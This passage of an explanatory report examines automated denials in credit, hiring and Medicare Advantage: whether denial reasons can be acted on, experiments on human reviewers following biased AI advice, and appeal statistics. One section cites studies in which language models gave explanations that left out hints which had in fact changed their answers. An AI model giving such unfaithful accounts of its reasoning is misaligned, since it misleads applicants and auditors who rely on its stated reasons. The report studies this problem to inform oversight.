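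A lender that wanted to avoid complaints could try several defensible methods of explaining a denial and send the most innocuous reasons. An applicant who saw only the letter could not tell that the lender had done this. An auditor would need to know which tool and comparison the lender used, and whether it chose them in advance.

### Whether an applicant can act on the reasons

A reason may accurately reflect why a model refused an applicant and still not help that person get approved. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to find each of the 3,000 refused applicants a feasible path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. For complex models, the proposed changes often did not reverse the refusal unless the researchers allowed many changes or impractically large ones. Changes to broader groups of related features worked better. Applicants who narrowly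 missed approval might do better, since the sample included people far from the cut-off, for whom any path would be long.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured the problem more directly. For each feature they calculated

responsiveness = share of the feasible changes to that feature alone that lead to approval

One example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none, and the model would approve her in two of these three cases, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

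Researchers trained models on three public credit datasets and explained each refusal with the four highest-ranked features from SHAP or LIME. One dataset covered 5,842 people with home equity credit lines. For a logistic regression model trained on it, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations included no feature that could have led to approval on its own.

These figures make the tools look worse than they are, because only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have gained approval by changing one feature. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had no path to approval. A list of separate features could not have helped the last two groups in the way the test required. Among applicants with a one-feature path, SHAP identified a useful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. These results are still poor, since these applicants' refusals were the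 easiest to reverse.

Results varied widely between datasets. In one with about 120,000 people, the corresponding figure for SHAP was 73%. In a German dataset of 1,000, SHAP identified no useful features for any refused applicant, even though 74% of them could have gained approval by changing one feature. The researchers treated only 9 of the 36 German features as changeable, so applicants could not change most of the features SHAP could name. Removing unchangeable features from the explanations helped, but in the home equity data it raised the share of applicants with at least one useful feature only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

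Even a useful feature can mislead when the letter leaves out the direction and size of the change needed, as US law allows. One applicant with an income of 4,100 a month would have been approved only if her income had been lower by at least 581. A letter giving "monthly income" as the reason would have been accurate, but she would naturally have tried to earn more. Another applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The model would have accepted him at 66%, rejected him at 55% and accepted him again below about 50%. In this part of the study, fewer than 7% of explanations contained any feature that, changed alone in the direction people would expect, would have led to approval at every value past some threshold.

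When a model refuses applicants for earning slightly too much, the refusals probably reflect a fault in the model more than the applicants' creditworthiness. No lender would defend such a rule. A counterfactual explanation would expose the fault by showing that the applicant would have been approved with a slightly lower income, whereas giving only "monthly income" as the reason conceals it.

Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders instead choose reasons by responsiveness, or whether changing a feature could lead to approval. Changing any one feature in their explanations could lead to approval, but only because the method selects features that meet this test. The method would give no reasons to applicants who could not gain approval by changing a single feature. If no combination of changes could lead to approval, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or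 regulators.

This solves one problem but can hide the reason for a denial. In an example they give, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. Telling a 62-year-old to save more would be cruel, but she has a strong interest in knowing that her age decided the outcome. US law lets some credit scoring systems consider age, and she may want to find out whether this one is allowed to. A letter that left out age because she can't change it would also break the rule against omitting a principal reason. A better letter would give the principal reasons first, then either a change that would lead to approval or a plain statement that no change would.

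### Reasons written by a language model

A lender could also ask a language model to assess an application and write the denial letter. The reasons in the letter may not match what drove the decision, because the model generates them the same way it generates any other text. They may be easier to read than a list of features but less faithful to how the decision was made.

To test whether a model gives the real reasons for its answer, researchers add something to the question that they know will influence the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations gave plausible arguments for the choice without mentioning the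 pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The percentages come from test questions rather than loan files, and later models may behave differently, so they don't show how accurate credit letters are. But a lender can run the same kind of test on its own system by submitting Ana's file twice, changing only her utilisation. If the decision changes and the letter still gives only her missed payments as the reason, that reason is incomplete at best.

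## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

If a lender turns Ana down because a bank misreported her credit limit, somebody has to notice the mistake before the decision can change. Many safeguards rely on an employee to check the software's recommendation before it takes effect. Researchers can test such checks by giving people advice of known quality and recording how they use it. In the experiments below, people often accept bad advice and often ignore good advice.

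### Hiring and lending with fair or biased advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant would have done as an employee or a borrower.

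The researchers then trained machine-learning models on these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from an interview questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or neither. Professionals earned more if they picked applicants who performed well. The researchers told those who had the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

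Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, its strongest possible recommendation, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so this rate would be expected if they followed the model in one choice out of ten and guessed in the rest. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones.

Earlier summaries of the experiment give different impressions. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) said the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said they were "just as likely to follow" advice from either kind of system. Both statements fit the final figures, but the later one could suggest that the professionals usually followed a biased system's advice, when they mostly did not.

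Ignoring the advice cost them money, as the average results show.

| Task and model | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic model (points repaid) | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair model (points repaid) | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic model (correct sums) | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair model (correct sums) | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals without advice averaged 109.1 points and 59.1 sums, no better than if they had picked applicants at random. The models were trained on data from these same applicants, so their advantage would probably be smaller with new ones.

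The advice still affected who was chosen. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair models removed this preference, while the generic models moved choices towards men and away from Italians. The report's summary describes the effect on gender as a bias against women, but its results chapter describes a fall in gender discrimination, because the initial preference was for women. The fair models did not stop German professionals from preferring German applicants.

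The EDPS considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. These professionals had the authority to overrule the model, a financial incentive to choose well and a warning about discrimination, yet some of the generic models' bias still affected applicants. They presumably reduced that bias by ignoring most of the advice, but in doing so they also lost most of the useful advice.

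### CV screening with racially biased recommendations

People followed advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 US adults, recruited online, to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, half of them well paid and half badly paid. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two candidates were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to pick three of the other four, so every valid shortlist favoured one group.

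The researchers decided which candidates the supposed AI recommended. In the severe conditions, it recommended candidates from only one group. In the moderate conditions, they ran CVs through three real language models, measured how often white candidates ranked highest, and used that rate or reversed it. The table gives the results for the well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
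|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. When the bias was severe, participants resisted a little but still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

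Some participants said the recommendations had not been important to them, but severe bias still affected their choices. These shifted by an average of only 4 percentage points when the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to resist a bias they recognise.

The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse one. For a single vacancy, using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable. The discrimination is visible only across many shortlists, which a manager who checks one vacancy at a time never compares. A bias audit is better suited to finding this kind of fault than a human reviewer.

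The closely matched applicants in Wilson's experiment may also explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The JRC's applicants differed in income, education and other respects, and the professionals had stated which characteristics they preferred before they saw any advice. They had also read a description of how the model treated gender and nationality. Wilson's participants had to decide under time pressure, with no warning about the model. People probably rely on advice most when they have no strong view of their own. If so, neither 55% nor 90% is a good estimate of how often a working recruiter follows a score.

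### Missing the largest errors

A reviewer who makes a few unnecessary changes can still be useful if she catches the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They asked 292 people to predict how well others had done in a maths test. Participants could take a recommendation from a statistical model or an almost identical one from other people. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

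Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the recommendation by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency break".

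The limited information given to participants may explain this seemingly odd result. The participants, students at a technical university in Zurich, saw a short profile of each person. A model makes its largest errors about people whose profiles are misleading, such as someone with excellent marks who did badly on the day. The same profile would mislead a human reader, so the wrong prediction would seem sensible. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would apply to any reviewer who sees only the software's inputs.

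### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. It is roughly the opposite of algorithm aversion, and both can occur among people doing the same job. Many of Wilson's participants showed automation bias, as did the radiologists whose accuracy fell when software suggested the wrong category for a mammogram. The JRC's professionals mostly showed algorithm aversion.

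The design of a screen can encourage automation bias. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. Staff see the tool's assessment first and then confirm or change it, without recording a judgement of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The agreement rate alone doesn't prove that staff defer to the tool, because a careful reviewer would also nearly always agree if most inmates were rated low risk and most of those ratings were right. The low accuracy of the positive predictions is more worrying, because those are the ones a reviewer should question.

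People may also accept advice when it agrees with what they already think. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. In the JRC experiment, professionals who said they preferred women or Italians chose more of them. This preference had about the same influence with a fair model, a generic model or no model, so the advice did not stop people from acting on their biases or lead them to act on them more strongly.

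People rely more on the first figure they see when they are short of time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Rastogi and colleagues that found this effect in people working with AI. Wilson's four-minute limit imitated the pace of real CV screening, but every participant had the same limit, so the experiment cannot show how much time pressure affected the results.

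Responsibility is harder to study in a laboratory, where nobody loses a job for a bad decision. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, and they compare this to obeying an authority. The JRC researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. An employee who thinks this way may notice that a score is unfair and still consider it someone else's responsibility.

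### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies in Green's view do harm by making faulty systems look legitimate. Because an official signs each decision, an agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. When the tool does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the official.

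Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act. He would use human monitors only in cases where someone has shown that they prevent harm.

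This is a strong argument against assuming that oversight works, but whether it shows that oversight can't work depends on how closely the experiments resemble the job. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, sets out the case for human oversight, including the claim that people can bring empathy and take individual circumstances into account. The JRC's professionals similarly said in interviews that they could judge a case on its particulars and assess soft qualities better than software.

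A hiring manager who has met a candidate, or a nurse who has watched a patient try the stairs, knows something that the software does not. These experiments gave reviewers little chance to use such knowledge. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately restricted the models to information that the professionals could also see, which made for a clean comparison but removed the main advantage a human might have. Wilson's participants read only CVs.

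The reply to Green is plausible, but these experiments do not confirm it. It also does not cover a manager who sees only the score and the application form. She has no extra information to contribute, so Green's objection applies in full to a policy that relies on her. Even when reviewers do have extra information, it can be worthless, as when an interviewer's sense that a candidate "wouldn't fit in" is only prejudice. To meet Green's test, an organisation would have to show that what its reviewers know improves their decisions.

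### Testing the proposed improvements

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's output is a promising change. The experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* simulated a tool like RisCanvi and varied whether participants saw its assessment before or after they judged a case. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before judging the case. But a recruiter who has to rate every application before seeing its score saves no time by using the score.

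The evidence for training is weak. Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before they screened CVs. This test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Those who took it first made about 13% more choices that went against stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The order of the tasks did have a statistically significant effect on how people treated well-paid and badly paid jobs, but this does not show that they became more willing to overrule the AI.

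Experience did not obviously help either. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that knowing about AI in hiring, or having hired people, protected participants. More than half of the JRC's professionals often used decision-support software at work, yet the professionals as a group chose no better than chance. Neither study tested training in recognising when a particular system fails. The JRC's interviewees asked for similar help, namely guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether they had been right.

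Explanations have had mixed results. The JRC's models graded each characteristic separately, so a professional could see that an applicant had gained two plus signs for being male, yet people followed the model that favoured men as often as the fair one. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier experiments on more usual explanations. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice but no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations could reduce accuracy.

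Daish and colleagues tested a picture meant to show how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. Forty-eight people without legal training made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus the picture. With the picture, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they worked alone, and slightly less than with advice only. But the researchers deliberately balanced the recommendations and generated the displayed levels of bias at random, so the warnings carried no information about which recommendations were biased. The experiment therefore shows that a warning about bias can make people decide more evenly, but not that they can tell which recommendations are biased.

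Making reviewers accountable could backfire if it makes disagreement harder than agreement. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it, and the second group let more errors through. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did.

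Checking a table of emissions is very different from judging a person's job application, but the result bears on a common proposal to review the decisions in which staff override a system. Gaudeul and colleagues support such reviews because some overrides reflect prejudice, as their own data show. But if an override requires a written justification and an audit while agreement takes one click, staff will probably override less. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) lists freedom to act independently without fear of repercussions among the EDPS's conditions for effective oversight. An organisation could address both concerns by asking for a short reason whether staff agree or override, and by auditing a sample of agreements along with the overrides.

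Organisations could also test their reviewers by adding cases with known errors to the ordinary workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of this general kind, and warns that without it human oversight might make things worse for the people affected.

### Checking every case and hearing an appeal

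All these experiments concern people who check software's advice as a routine part of deciding. A reviewer who hears an appeal has a different task, and some arithmetic shows why she may do better at it with no more skill. Let p be the share of cases the software got wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes. She improves the results only if

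p × c > (1 − p) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the software's wrong decisions and wrongly changes a tenth of its correct ones. If the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, she corrects 5 errors and introduces 9, so the organisation would make fewer mistakes without her. If she reviews only contested refusals, and the software is wrong in 40 out of 100 of these, she corrects 20 errors and introduces 6. For her review to reduce errors overall, she must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one when the software's error rate is 10%, but only more than one and a half times as likely when it is 40%.

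The 40% figure is invented. Appeals raise the share of errors among reviewed cases only if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. They often have reason to, since a borrower usually knows whether she missed a payment, but confidence and free time also influence who appeals. If a reviewer who sees only appeals wrongly reverses a refusal, the lender or insurer bears the cost. A reviewer who checks every case can also wrongly take a job or a loan away from someone the software rightly approved.

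An appeal can also bring new evidence. An employee who checks the rehabilitation patient's predicted discharge date against the same few facts that the software used cannot tell that the date is wrong. If the patient appeals and encloses a note from her physiotherapist saying that she can't climb stairs, the reviewer no longer has to predict her recovery better than the software did, and instead decides whether the note meets the terms of the policy. An appeal that only asks the insurer to look again gives the reviewer no new evidence.

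Appeals may have some of the same weaknesses. The reviewer of an appeal usually knows that the software refused the claim and that a colleague agreed, so she has two earlier judgements to defer to. She may also have little time, and she works for the organisation that would have to pay the claim.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the JRC experiment, distinguishes between reviewing AI suggestions before they take effect and reviewing decisions that people have appealed. The experiment tested only the first kind of review, and none of the other experiments described here tested appeals with new evidence. The study of Kim's refused loan came closest, because one version let the applicant add information, but it measured how fair the procedure seemed, not whether the decision was correct.

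A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take refusals for which they know the correct result, and give some reviewers the original file and others the same file with the applicant's new evidence. Within each group, half of the reviewers would see the software's recommendation and half would not. The researchers could then count how many wrong refusals each group corrected and how many correct ones it overturned. Records of real appeals can't supply these numbers, because they show how often reviewers reversed a refusal but not how often they should have.

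## Records of appeals against health insurance denials

Private insurers within Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must report to the government how many requests for care they deny, how many denials patients appeal, and how many the insurers then reverse. These reports cover millions of decisions, but patients appeal just over one in ten denials, so the records don't show whether the rest were right.

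### How an appeal works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorization (approval before treatment) for only a few services. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, 99% of members need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

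Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed sum per patient, however much care the patient receives. The US health department's inspector general warns in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) that this may tempt insurers to increase their profits by denying care.

A patient whose Medicare health plan denies her request can go without the care, pay for it herself or appeal. She or her doctor has 65 days to start an appeal. *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, a guide on Medicare's website, describes five levels of appeal. The time limits below are for care she has not yet received. Those for the higher levels come from the *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

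| Level | Who decides | Time limit | Minimum amount in dispute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | None |
| 2 | An independent reviewer under contract to Medicare | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | None |
| 3 | A judge or attorney at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | None in statute | $200 |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | None in statute | None |
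| 5 | A federal district court | None listed | $1,960 |

If the insurer upholds its own denial, it must automatically send the case to the independent reviewer. From the third level of appeal on, the patient must request each review within 60 days of the previous decision.

A patient who needs a place in a nursing facility usually waits in hospital during the appeal. The procedure is different when care has already begun, as with the woman in the rehabilitation clinic whose insurer stops paying on a predicted discharge date. The insurer must notify her of that date, and she can make a fast appeal directly to an outside reviewer. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, coverage ends on the date in the notice unless the reviewer reverses the insurer's decision. She may have to pay for the extra days if she stays and loses, but she gives up the fast appeal if she leaves on or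 before that date.

### The figures for 2024 and 2025

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those in whole or in part. About a quarter of the denials were partial; for example, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

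For 2025, insurers in several markets had to publish some of these figures on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and the federal marketplace, where people buy individual plans.

| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
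|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures can't be used to tell whether Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter, because they were compiled differently. The 2024 figures come from counts that insurers sent to the government and include urgent requests. The 2025 figures cover insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members, and the overturn rate leaves out urgent requests. Some insurers may also have combined internal appeals with appeals to outside reviewers, because CMS seems to have clarified only in early 2026 that the metric should include every level of appeal.

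The averaging also differs. Most insurers published percentages without the underlying counts, so KFF had to weight each insurer by its membership. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One hears 900 appeals and overturns 90% of the denials, and the other hears 100 and overturns 40%. Pooling their appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, but weighting by membership gives 65%. The change in method could account for much of the apparent fall from 80.7% to 67%.

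Weighting by membership could also help explain the apparent rise in denials from 7.7% to 12%. It gives more influence on the average to insurers that received fewer requests per member, and in 2024 those insurers generally denied a larger share of requests.

### How many denials could have been wrong

Patients appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials in 2024. Insurers overturned about 93 of these and upheld about 22, while the other 885 denials were not reviewed on appeal.

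Suppose for the moment that every appeal reached the correct result. Then the share of all denials that were wrong is

0.093 + 0.885 × u

where u is the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If all of the unappealed denials were correct, u is 0 and 9% of denials were wrong. If none were correct, u is 1 and 98% were wrong. The appeal records are consistent with any figure in between.

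The range narrows when more people appeal and lose. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the inspector general's findings on three kinds of care after a hospital stay, based on requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column shows the same calculation for each kind of care.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
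|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The nursing facility figures look the most damning. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reasonably treats the 95% overturn rate as a sign that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and as a reason to worry about the denials nobody appealed. But 82% of the nursing facility denials went unappealed, and the 95% rate applies to them only if they resembled the ones patients appealed.

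### Who appeals, and why insurers change their minds

Appealed denials are likely to differ from those that patients accept. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the denial was clearly wrong and offers to write a letter, or if a relative has time to make phone calls. Someone whose request was weak may accept the denial, and so may someone who got 10 of the 14 sessions she wanted. If the strongest cases are the ones appealed, the overturn rate exaggerates how often denials are wrong.

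Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that patients appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials in every year. If patients had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the overturn rate. The consistently high rate suggests that many people who came close to appealing would have won, but it provides little evidence about the great majority who may never have considered an appeal.

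A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer's first reviewer made a mistake. The appeal may have supplied a document missing from the original request. In that case, the denial was still wrongful by the definition used here, since the patient met the criteria all along, but the doctor's office may have been at fault. A better prediction model would not have helped the patient, but a letter naming the missing document might have.

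Insurers may also reverse denials for their own reasons. KFF points out that an insurer's star rating, Medicare's public measure of plan quality, suffers if the insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer then disagrees. When few patients appeal, an insurer spends little by reversing a denial it might have defended. Medicaid and marketplace plans face no automatic outside review, and the inspector general has suggested that this may help explain why they overturn fewer denials.

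If that explanation is right and insurers sometimes overturn correct denials to avoid a review, even the lower limit of 9% calculated above is too high. But insurers judge their own decisions at the first level of appeal, so some of the denials they uphold may be wrong too. We can't tell from the comparison between markets which error is larger, because the patients and treatments also differ.

### An independent check on a random sample

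The way to learn about unappealed denials is to have someone else decide a random sample of denials again. For its 2022 report, the inspector general drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined every case file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them.

HHS OIG estimated from a random sample that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Four in five appealed denials were overturned, so by this estimate the overturn rate alone would greatly overstate the share of all denials that were wrong.

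The reviewers also found that some insurers had denied these requests using criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had said that the documents were insufficient when the records already in the file were enough to justify the treatment.

The sample also gives a rough idea of how many errors appeals corrected. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 of every 100 denials and insurers overturned at least 6. If those 6 were all among the 13 wrongful denials, appeals corrected nearly half of the errors, which would mean that wrongly denied patients were much more likely to appeal than the overall rate suggests. But if most of the 6 succeeded because of new documents, they may not have been among the 13, and appeals would have corrected far fewer errors. The earlier formula for uncorrected errors needs the appeal rate among wrongly denied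 patients, which neither source measures.

The 13% figure is old and imprecise. With a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may not use prior authorization rules that make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, which should have prevented some of the errors the reviewers found. The rate could also be much higher for nursing facilities than the average for all services, since reversals on appeal alone amounted to 17% of all nursing facility denials in June 2024.

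### Why so few patients appeal

A sick person may not be able to wait for an appeal. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, published by LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that decisions on nursing facility appeals took six days on average, and that 17% took ten days or more. Many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital, so an appeal can cost them money even if they win. A patient might reasonably accept cheaper care at home that is available immediately instead of appealing.

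Patients who win an appeal may still have to file another. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes an 80-year-old woman who had to file more than ten appeals while trying to regain mobility after a hip operation, because her insurer kept issuing notices that it would stop paying for her nursing facility.

Another patient, aged 82, had multiple sclerosis and a broken leg. She received her first notice after seven days, although her doctors thought she needed at least eight weeks. She filed six appeals, spending about 20 hours a week on them, and left after the last denial. Her wounds worsened and surgeons amputated her leg.

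Lipschutz works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helps patients with appeals and so sees the worst cases. But he also cites figures from Acentra Health, the contractor that hears fast appeals in 29 states. In Acentra's review of Medicare Advantage nursing facility stays between May 2024 and April 2025, 27% of the notices were repeats within the same stay, and one patient received 12. Its reviewers disagreed with the insurer in 77% of the repeat appeals. Since January 2025, CMS has told insurers that they must state what has changed in a patient's condition if she appeals again after winning. Lipschutz also wants a rule barring a new notice for at least 14 days after a patient wins.

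These accounts are all of people who appealed, so they show how burdensome an appeal can be but not why other people didn't appeal. Some patients may not understand the denial. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with terms their insurer used. Others may assume they will lose, which would be an expensive mistake if their chances of winning were similar to those of people who appeal nursing facility denials.

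Large differences between insurers suggest that patients' determination only partly explains how often denials are appealed. In 2024, members of CVS plans appealed 19.9% of denials and members of Kaiser plans 1.6%, according to KFF. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle disagreements before a formal request or be less inclined to appeal against their own organisation. Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate, 51.0%, so the few appeals its members made were not especially strong.

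### Whether software made the decision

None of these records shows which denials involved AI. Insurers report denials but not whether a nurse read the file, a model scored it, or an employee confirmed the model's recommendation.

The closest thing to evidence concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth-owned contractor whose nH Predict software is the subject of a lawsuit discussed later. It handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge says that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide requests and lengths of stay, and blames such tools for how often these decisions are wrong.

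The figures don't support that conclusion on their own. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials as often as other denials, insurers must have overturned about 92% of the other appealed denials for the overall rate to be 95%. An overturn rate above 90% therefore seems normal for nursing facility denials, whoever makes them. The higher denial rate is better evidence of a problem at naviHealth, but it could also come from the contractor's instructions or the kinds of patients it handles.

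Congress may require insurers to report more detail. The 2025 version of the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would make them report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, according to KFF. Henry reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that a House committee approved a 2026 version in July. These counts would be more useful if insurers also had to report appeals against those denials separately and distinguish software that makes decisions from software that only recommends them.

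### Employers and lenders

The reporting rules behind these figures apply to health insurers, so they produce no comparable record of rejected job applicants or refused borrowers. They also don't cover all health insurance. KFF notes that no public prior authorization data exist for the plans that private employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

A comparable record for hiring or credit would need to count refusals, requests for review and changed decisions. Those counts would have the same gap as Medicare's, and probably a wider one where applicants have no formal appeal. An employer or lender could learn more by paying an independent reviewer to decide a random sample of its refusals again. The reviewer could check a borrower's file against the lender's published criteria. Job applications would be harder to check because two competent managers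 may disagree about who should have got the interview.

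## Inspections of hiring systems in use

Employers publish no record of appeals by rejected applicants, so the best evidence about automated hiring comes from people who have examined how employers use it. The UK's data protection regulator has talked to employers and read their documents. In New York City, where employers must publish bias audits, researchers have searched for the audits and state officials have checked how the city enforces the law.

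### What the UK regulator saw

The example of red, amber and green scores comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The report draws on more than 30 employers that voluntarily talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers mostly used automated tools before applicants met anyone, for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduate jobs, where applicants have little experience to compare. The tools scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and performance in psychometric tests or games. Some predicted personality from what candidates said in video interviews and how they said it.

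Most employers called these tools decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose which candidates advanced. The ICO concluded that many of the tools were in practice rejecting people without meaningful human involvement. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented this when they had many applications to review.

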